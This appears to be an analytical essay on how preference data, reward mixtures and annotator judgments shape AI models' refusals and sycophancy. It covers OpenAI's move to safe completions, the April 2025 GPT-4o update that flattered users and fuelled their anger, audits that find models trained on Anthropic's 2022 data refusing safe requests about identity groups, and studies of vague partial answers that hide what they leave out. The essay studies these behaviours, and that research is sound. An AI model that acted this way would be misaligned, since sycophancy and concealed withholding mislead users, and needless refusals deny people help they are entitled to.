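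The lead in helpfulness was 23 percentage points in the controlled pair and 24 in the production pair, so the change of method alone can produce an advantage about as large as GPT-5's. The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. The reviewers applied their own standards, so this result does not depend on an AI grader that shares OpenAI's new norm.

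When safe-completion models gave unsafe answers, the answers tended to be less dangerous. The share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower in the controlled pair and half as large for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3. On a separate set of 620 biology prompts, an AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled pair were equally safe on the biology prompts, but safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point.

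### Tests outside OpenAI's experiments

In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-governmental organisation, reported that GPT-5 gave significantly more harmful responses in ChatGPT than GPT-4o had. According to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025), the organisation also claimed that safe completions were less effective than refusals at preventing unsafe output. Landymore writes in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that the problem was greatest on subjects such as suicide and self-harm.

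This finding and OpenAI's could both be right. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 and sorted their prompts into illegal activity, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, with no category for self-harm. The organisation may also have applied a different norm from OpenAI's. A response that gives general information about a dangerous subject can succeed under OpenAI's new policy but fail under a policy that calls for refusal.

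In OpenAI's own comparison, the fast version of GPT-5, which answers most questions in ChatGPT, did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests about violent and non-violent wrongdoing but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI judged the violations involving sexually exploitative content to be of low severity. It credited safe completions with the improvements. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* confirms that both the chat models and the reasoning models had this training, but OpenAI reported no controlled comparison for the chat models, so it is unknown how much the method contributed to the gains or the losses.

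*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models adjust their help to the user's intent. It uses 115 tasks, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, plus four rewordings of the dual-use one. It multiplies safety by helpfulness, much as OpenAI does in training, but gives every unsafe response a score of 0. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, ranked first of 20 models, with 0.56 out of 1 overall and 0.63 on dual-use requests, compared with averages of 0.42 and 0.48. GPT-5.4 also wrote the test prompts, which may have affected its score.

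Despite its lead, GPT-5.4 was about as safe on average as Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from 2024, though it was more consistent across the three versions of a task. To find out why models gave unsafe answers to dual-use requests, the researchers showed the models the same requests again and asked what kind of response was appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal for requests it had originally answered with unsafe detail, so it could identify the response that the norm required but did not reliably produce it.

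Giving only general information did not reliably make an answer safe either. These are the results for dual-use requests, averaged across all the models:

| Type of response | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original request | 58% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 19% |

OpenAI defines a safe completion as high-level guidance without operational detail. That definition may be too loose, because a high-level answer can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics question left out figures, but it also referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

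The table does not show that changing the type of response would reduce the risk by the same amount, because the models may have given high-level answers to the most dangerous requests. The AI grader was also lenient. In a check on another model's dual-use replies, human raters scored the harm 0.71 points higher on average than the grader did, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Whether models responded safely also still depended on how a request was worded. On average, they answered every version safely for only 53% of dual-use requests, and gave a mixture of safe and unsafe answers for 25%. GPT-5.4's score typically varied by 0.27 between rewordings of a request, but by only 0.08 among its safe responses. Most of the variation therefore came from switching between safe and unsafe responses, as o3 had done when the researchers reworded the pyrotechnics question.

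Safe completions were much rarer when requests included images. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of any group of models, averaging only 7.9%. The smallest GPT-5 model reached 12.9% but was the least stable when the researchers altered the inputs slightly.

OpenAI's later reports mostly compare one safe-completion model with another. OpenAI states in the GPT-5.5 system card that most declines in the model's scores for disallowed content were not statistically significant. It also had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in real conversations with GPT-5.4, but warned that such tests become less accurate as users' requests change. GPT-5.4 already had safe-completion training, so these results provide little evidence about the original move away from refusals.

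Other researchers have tried to produce similar replies without retraining, by adjusting a model's internal activity as it writes. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that existing techniques of this kind, including one designed specifically to steer models towards safe content, still often produced short, fixed refusals.

### The GPT-4o update and its rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in April, when OpenAI changed the mixture of rewards without meaning to change the norm:

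| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| 25 April | It completed the release |
| 27 April | After two days of monitoring, it concluded that the model was not behaving as expected, and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation |
| 28 April | It began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
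| 29 April | It published a short explanation |
| 2 May | It published a longer one |

Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written policy and whether users like the response. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes involving more recent data and memory, which lets the model draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable responses, and that memory sometimes made the effects worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased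 sycophancy broadly.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It is an informed guess, since OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update. The software developer Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin".

The assessment is at least plausible. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and an invented example shows how several acceptable changes could add up to a bad one. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the policy is equally likely to give a frank reply or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank reply 1.0 point higher. The users' ratings, after weighting, take 0.8 points off that lead, and some other change takes off 0.3. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the optimal policy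 would be:

| Reward mixture | Lead of the frank reply | Frank replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | +1.0 | 73% |
| With users' ratings | +0.2 | 55% |
| With the other change | +0.7 | 67% |
| With both | −0.1 | 48% |

The flattering reply scores higher than the frank one only when both changes are made together. Flattery also becomes more common before the ranking reverses, so a test of only which reply scores higher would miss part of the decline. The primary signal is accurate for both replies throughout.

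### Why the checks did not stop the release

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test models on fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI chose to trust the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

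The offline results were weak evidence because none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the approval process did not yet include that work.

The A/B tests had a different weakness. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how much people used the model. OpenAI had just added the same kind of ratings to the reward, so a model trained to please users in the moment would do well on them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy partly as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to make responses look better without improving them. Testing a model on more users' immediate reactions will not reveal such a quirk if those users share it.

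Users' requests had changed too. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. This prompt shift made the gap in the evaluations more serious, because agreeing too readily may do much more harm to someone thinking of leaving a marriage than to someone who wants help with a birthday poem.

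### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI first promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collected and used feedback. It also planned to use training and system prompts to steer models explicitly away from sycophancy, let more users test models before release, and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. It argued that a single default could not suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

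In its longer account in May, OpenAI also announced changes to its approval process. It said that problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if A/B tests looked good. It planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, measure how well models followed the Model Spec, and sometimes run an early trial with volunteers. It also promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

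When training GPT-5, OpenAI used a grader to score how sycophantic the model's responses were and made that score part of the reward. In offline tests, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 0.052, and GPT-5 Thinking 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The comparison was with the most recent GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn. OpenAI does not say whether the same grader produced the training reward and the test scores. If so, over-optimising for that grader could make the improvement look larger than it was.

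OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance when it updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. It had consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and it reported a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted in sensitive conversations.

### Changing the norm and changing the mixture

When OpenAI introduced safe completions, it changed both the written norm and the reward. A refusal that had been a good example under the old policy could now be a poor one, so OpenAI needed to replace the demonstrations, and reverting to an earlier model would have restored the old norm. The GPT-4o update changed only the mixture of rewards. Judgments that favoured frank replies were still correct but counted for less, and reverting to the previous model removed all the sycophancy the update had added.

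The ratings also made users into annotators, though users who press thumbs-up have not read the Model Spec and do not have to follow it. By adding their ratings to the reward, OpenAI gave weight to whatever norms those users applied, and these conflicted with its own on some subjects. A developer that looked only for revisions to its written policy or its annotators' instructions would have missed this change of norm in April 2025.

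The Model Spec gave OpenAI a standard for judging the new behaviour a failure, but OpenAI had no test for that part of the document when it approved the update. Before training, a developer can check whether the rewards conflict with such a standard by scoring frank and flattering replies to the same bad plan. The check should use the complete reward mixture, because the primary signal could rank every pair correctly and still be outweighed by the other signals.

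## Audits of old datasets and studies of what people prefer

OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o problem within days because it was monitoring a live product. Nobody monitors an old preference dataset that way. Once a developer publishes one, other researchers may train on it for years, even if the norm changes. To find out whether its judgments still match what people want, researchers have to read the stored responses and ask people which they prefer now.

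### What "harmless" meant in practice

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the comparisons Anthropic released in 2022. About 42,000 of them come from red-teaming, where the response crowdworkers did not choose counted as the better one.

The auditors first used a clustering algorithm to sort the red-teamers' prompts into ten groups. Nine covered subjects such as racist language, theft, privacy, violence and drugs, and the tenth contained irrelevant prompts. Anthropic had not defined harm for its crowdworkers, so some asked about violent crimes while others asked what the assistant would write in alphabet soup. The dataset does not record how serious each request was, so both kinds count equally in training.

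They then read 400 conversations to draw up categories, and labelled a random tenth of the harmlessness data, about 4,200 conversations, by hand:

| Preferred response | What the category covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses, or explains why the subject is harmful and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Misunderstands the request, repeats it, asks for more information or produces nonsense | 44.5% |
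| Harmful | Answers the red-teamer's request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

Fewer than one in eight of the "better" responses were good replies to harmful requests. In one conversation, a user asked about paying a worker off the books, and the preferred reply recommended places to buy a slave.

Crowdworkers only had to judge which response was less harmful, so a preferred response can be harmful even when its label is correct. The 88% figure is therefore not the share of labels that are wrong. The auditors classified the preferred responses without comparing the pairs again, so they did not count how many labels a new norm would reverse. Their figures show how rarely the data contains a response worth imitating.

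The auditors also applied their own norm when they accepted the crowdworkers' idea of what was harmful and checked whether the assistant had declined the request. One red-teaming prompt was "what are some cuss words in english?" A plain list of swear words would presumably count as harmful in the audit, though a permissive norm would allow it. Some of the 43.7% may therefore be responses that a developer would now accept.

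One author labelled each conversation. When the team relabelled 400 of them, agreement between the two sets of labels was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The totals were close, with 54 acceptable responses in one set and 60 in the other, so the overall percentages are more dependable than the label on any one conversation.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic's data. In BeaverTails, a later safety dataset, the original annotators marked 45% of the preferred responses as harmful.

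### What models learned from the data

To see how the data affects a model, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models that had not had extensive safety training. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it on the comparisons with DPO. They used the helpfulness data alone, the full dataset, and a version that excluded conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the resulting models on XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark.

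| Model | Training data | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
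| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The harmlessness data taught all three models to refuse, but the auditors also counted some confused replies as refusals. They searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the models trained on the full dataset often apologised for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's responses after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness data alone. Many of the preferred responses were confused replies, so the models had many examples to imitate. A reward model trained on the same data would not learn to imitate these replies, but it could still learn to score a confused reply above a harmful one.

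Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination, making 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older".

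This probably happens because "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts, where red-teamers were trying to provoke offensive replies, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness prompts. A model can reduce its training loss by treating the name of a group as a sign of danger, even though no annotator intended this.

Filtering removed only about 4% of the comparisons, and it lowered refusals of safe requests for nearly all the identity terms. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the filtered models also refused fewer unsafe requests on XSTest and may just refuse less often overall. Training another set of models after removing the same number of unrelated comparisons would help separate the two effects.

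The dataset remains popular. As of October 2026, Tanwar and Atanasova counted over 28,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, and more than 501 public reward models trained on it. These figures do not show that current commercial assistants depend on the dataset. Many downloads may come from students or automated programs that fetch the data repeatedly, and the companies that make the assistants rarely disclose what they train on.

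Old judgments can also influence research without entering any product. Chehbouni and colleagues examined 100 of the most influential papers that cite Anthropic's study, and fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset as a benchmark for methods of learning from preferences, or cited it as background. A reward model that had learned a newer norm would be marked wrong on such a benchmark wherever it disagreed with the 2022 crowdworkers.

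Half of the papers also mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually as something to accept in exchange for safety. The auditors argue that poor data causes part of this trade-off. This is convincing for identity terms, since refusing a safe question because it mentions Hispanic people doesn't make anyone safer.

### Which refusals people prefer

An audit can show that good replies are missing, but not which replies people would prefer instead. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight replies each, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The replies were to requests that might or might not be harmful.

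The requests sounded neutral, and the researchers gave participants a motivation for each one. For example, a participant might ask for interesting experiments with household chemicals, either as a science teacher planning a safe lesson or as someone trying to create dangerous reactions at home. GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply to each request:

- Direct refusal declines without elaboration.
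- Explained refusal declines and gives the reason.
- Redirection declines but offers related, safer information.
- Partial compliance gives general information in a deliberately vague reply, without saying that it is leaving anything out.
- Full compliance answers with specific, usable information.

Every participant made one benign and one malicious request to each of four chatbots, one for dangerous topics, one for offensive language, one for false information and one for privacy. In half of the conditions, the chatbots answered benign requests fully and refused malicious ones. In the other half, they did the reverse. The researchers rotated the refusal styles so that each participant saw every style once, and counted partial compliance as a style of refusal.

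This table shows how much each style changed the average rating compared with full compliance, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Style | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
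| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

People liked full answers best, but partial compliance cost less than half as much goodwill as a direct refusal on every measure.

Participants rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons, even though the partial answers hid the fact that anything was withheld. Participants had not seen a full answer to the same request, so they could not tell what was missing. Anthropic's 2026 constitution warns against giving a watered-down answer without telling the user. Zheng and colleagues did not test partial answers that told the user something was left out, so some of the style's popularity may depend on the concealment. A developer that wanted an honest version would need to test it separately.

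### Whether the user's motivation mattered

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the style of a reply matters far more than the user's motivation. Style accounted for 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, compared with 0.04% for motivation. The best predictor of satisfaction was how closely the reply matched what the participant expected. But participants rated both satisfaction and match after reading the reply, so someone who liked it may have given it high marks on every question.

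They also report that participants reacted more negatively to refusals when playing malicious users than when playing benign ones. Their published coefficients do not support this. The analysis includes separate terms for the reply's style, the user's motivation, and whether the chatbot treated the user correctly. In this experiment, refusing was correct whenever the user was malicious and wrong whenever the user was benign. The third term therefore follows entirely from the other two, and the analysis cannot separate their effects.

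Adding up the coefficients for each combination avoids the problem. These are the resulting differences from a full answer to a benign user:

| Style | Satisfaction, benign | Satisfaction, malicious | Appropriateness, benign | Appropriateness, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Partial compliance | −1.56 | −1.58 | −0.66 | −0.87 |
| Redirection | −3.01 | −2.80 | −2.02 | −1.72 |
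| Explained refusal | −3.16 | −2.54 | −1.92 | −1.28 |
| Direct refusal | −3.94 | −3.28 | −3.05 | −1.97 |

In the malicious role, participants were as satisfied with partial compliance as in the benign role, and more satisfied with the other refusals. They also rated a direct refusal about one point more appropriate than in the benign role. Motivation had an overall effect close to zero because malicious intent lowered the ratings of full answers but raised those of most refusals. The order of preference hardly changed, and participants in the malicious role still rated a full answer as more ethically appropriate than any refusal.

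### What models give and reward models favour

Zheng and colleagues also tested which styles nine language models used, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used 45 neutral requests of their own and 440 requests from CASE-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound harmful but can be harmless in context. Each model received three versions of each request, one with no motivation, one with a benign motivation and one with a malicious motivation. GPT-4o classified the replies.

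Partial compliance was rarer than the other refusal styles, especially when the motivation was malicious. These models all predate GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to give safe completions, so the result describes an earlier norm. It also depends on how partial compliance is defined, because a reply that gave general information and openly declined to go further would probably count as redirection here, though OpenAI could regard it as a good safe completion.

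The researchers also gave the five kinds of reply to six reward models, including GPT-4o acting as a judge. On the neutral requests, most gave high scores to full and partial compliance when the motivation was benign, and to direct and explained refusals when it was malicious. On CASE-Bench, the models' rankings differed, and two ranked full compliance first whatever the motivation. Zheng and colleagues report that partial compliance was often the lowest-ranked style of refusal on both sets of requests, and that several reward models ranked direct refusal first for malicious users.

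The low scores for partial replies conflict with the participants' ratings. They may help explain why models seldom complied partly, since a model trained to maximize such scores would learn to avoid partial replies. But the low scores may not come from outdated judgments. GPT-4o was told to make the partial replies vague, and a reward model may rank a vague reply low because it is poorly written. To test whether the norm was responsible, the researchers could have scored a clear, specific warning about household chemicals that left out only quantities and steps.

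### What the ratings leave out

Zheng and colleagues screened every reply, including the full answers, to make sure that it contained nothing harmful. This sensibly protected the participants, but it also meant that partial compliance had no dangerous information to withhold. The ratings show that people found partial compliance less annoying than a refusal, but they don't show whether it would have prevented any harm.

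Measuring safety requires checking what a reply would let someone do, because satisfaction surveys don't include the people an unsafe reply might harm. Uppaal and colleagues found that even high-level answers are often unsafe.

The participants were also playing roles, and the researchers could not confirm that they stayed in character. Someone pretending to want revenge on a neighbour loses nothing when a chatbot refuses. Each exchange was a single request and reply, so the study cannot show whether a real user would accept a vague answer or keep asking until they got the missing details.

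### Judging changes the judge

Zheng and colleagues recorded people's first reactions, but annotators judge hundreds of responses, and their standards can change as they work. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They observed nine software developers and other practitioners using a tool called EvalGen to check a language model's work. The model had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants chose criteria for a good output and rated outputs thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool looked for automated checks that matched their ratings.

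As they graded, participants added criteria and changed what existing ones meant. Several went back to revise earlier grades. One participant, who graded some outputs before choosing criteria, discovered rules that were missing from the model's instructions. Another, who chose criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

Nine people are too few to estimate how common such drift is, and extracting names from tweets is very different from judging a refusal. But the task was simple and no session lasted more than 75 minutes, so annotators working for weeks on sensitive requests could plausibly drift further. A single dataset could then contain a concept shift even if the developer never changed its instructions.

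It is less clear whether the later criteria are better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people adapted their criteria as they read outputs, and raises the question of whether this is genuine drift or a reaction to the particular outputs they saw. An annotator who reads ten rambling replies in a row may start rewarding brevity, but might have rewarded detail after ten curt ones. Giving two groups different outputs and then having both judge the same set would help answer this. If the groups' criteria converged, they would probably have discovered something about the task; otherwise, the outputs they read first would have shaped their standards.

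More recent work treats the drift as a normal part of deciding what one wants. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticises tools that require users to state their criteria in advance, and presents Attune, a scoring tool that builds criteria from examples. An easier precaution for preference data would be to have annotators practise before their labels count, then rejudge some of their early pairs at the end.

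Replacing people with AI judges would not settle what the standard should be. People in these studies changed their criteria without being asked, but the AI judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested usually gave the same verdict even when they reversed the criterion.

Annotators also disagree with one another at any given time. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted 100 disputed comparisons from each of two preference datasets by the cause of the disagreement. Annotators often differed over refusals, whether the model had declined for safety reasons or because it could not do the task, and they disagreed even when both responses were refusals. Mu and colleagues' rules at OpenAI specify when a refusal should be brief and when it should be sympathetic, but users may not agree on which they prefer.

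Developers sometimes remove examples that annotators disagree on. The original release of HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset, leaves out those with strong disagreement. This makes the remaining labels more consistent, but it may remove many of the borderline refusals that a new norm is most likely to affect.

Keeping only the majority's choice can also make a small shift in opinion look like a complete reversal of the norm. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer a refusal to partial compliance, and the dataset records the refusal as better. If one annotator in ten then switches to preferring partial compliance, the recorded label reverses. Recording how many annotators chose each response would avoid this.

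### Which changes training should follow

Developers could respond to these shifts by retraining on the newest judgments. Users know what they were trying to do, and criteria drift suggests that people understand their own standards better after seeing outputs. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers often had no good response to choose from, so their labels are weak evidence of what they would have wanted if offered one. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that developers should bring training closer to what users expect.

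This argument has a limit. Participants in the same study rated full answers highest even in a malicious role, so a developer that simply followed the ratings would stop refusing. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings had a similar weakness because they could favour agreeable replies over honest ones.

A system may also change the preferences it later learns from. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using a simulation of recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see in an online feed. Each simulated user has a preference vector $u_t$ at time $t$, and the value of an item with vector $x_t$ is the dot product $u_t^\top x_t$. Seeing items changes the user's preferences, so a recommender can raise its score either by finding items the user likes or by making the user easier to please.

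The usual score does not distinguish between the two because it always uses users' current preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore scored the same choices twice more, once using users' initial preferences and once using the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random items. The researchers call the changes that random items would produce natural preference shifts.

They compared recommenders that maximised immediate engagement with ones that planned ahead. They trained each kind with and without a penalty for choices that scored badly on the two additional measures:

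| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty scored best on engagement, the usual measure. But judged by their original preferences, its users would have got nothing of value from what they chose. Adding the penalty lowered its engagement score by about 30% and greatly improved the other two scores. The results were similar when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of the users, learned from 7,500 records of past behaviour, instead of on the simulated users themselves.

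Something similar could happen with an assistant. If a sycophantic model gets people used to constant agreement, they might start to find frank replies rude and rate them lower. New labels would then favor sycophantic replies, and the developer would see a reward model that agreed well with users' ratings.

The simulation shows only that this is possible. Carroll and colleagues programmed their simulated users to drift towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, and made them more predictable around certain preferences, which rewarded a recommender for steering them there. They acknowledge that not every real system offers such an incentive. Showing random items also has no obvious equivalent for an assistant, since nobody would learn much from random answers.

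Older preferences are not necessarily more authentic, either. People may want something new because they have learned from experience, and Carroll and colleagues do not want a system that keeps preferences fixed. Earlier assistants had also influenced the expectations of the people who provided the older labels. Going back to Anthropic's 2022 comparisons would replace any influence from today's models with the influence of models that often misinterpreted the question.

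Zheng and colleagues found that the style of a reply strongly predicted how ethical participants thought it was, and they suggest this is evidence that assistants change people's preferences. But the survey asked how appropriate that particular reply was, and someone with completely fixed standards would also rate a curt refusal and a full answer differently. Showing that preferences had changed would require people to judge the same replies before and after using an assistant.

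Collecting new preference ratings is most justified when users bear the consequences of an answer and can tell whether it worked. Users can judge well whether a warning about bleach was clear or condescending, but not how often other people would misuse quantities and steps. To estimate that misuse, a developer needs evidence about harm, no matter how many new ratings it collects.

For questions that users can judge, a developer could test whether using an assistant changes which replies people prefer. It could randomly assign volunteers to use an assistant trained under either the old norm or the new one for several weeks, then have both groups judge the same pairs of replies. If the groups agreed, their preferences would probably not depend much on which assistant they had used. If they disagreed, the developer would still have to find out whether the new assistant's users had learned something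 useful or had just got used to it. It might do this by telling both groups what each reply had left out and asking them to judge again.
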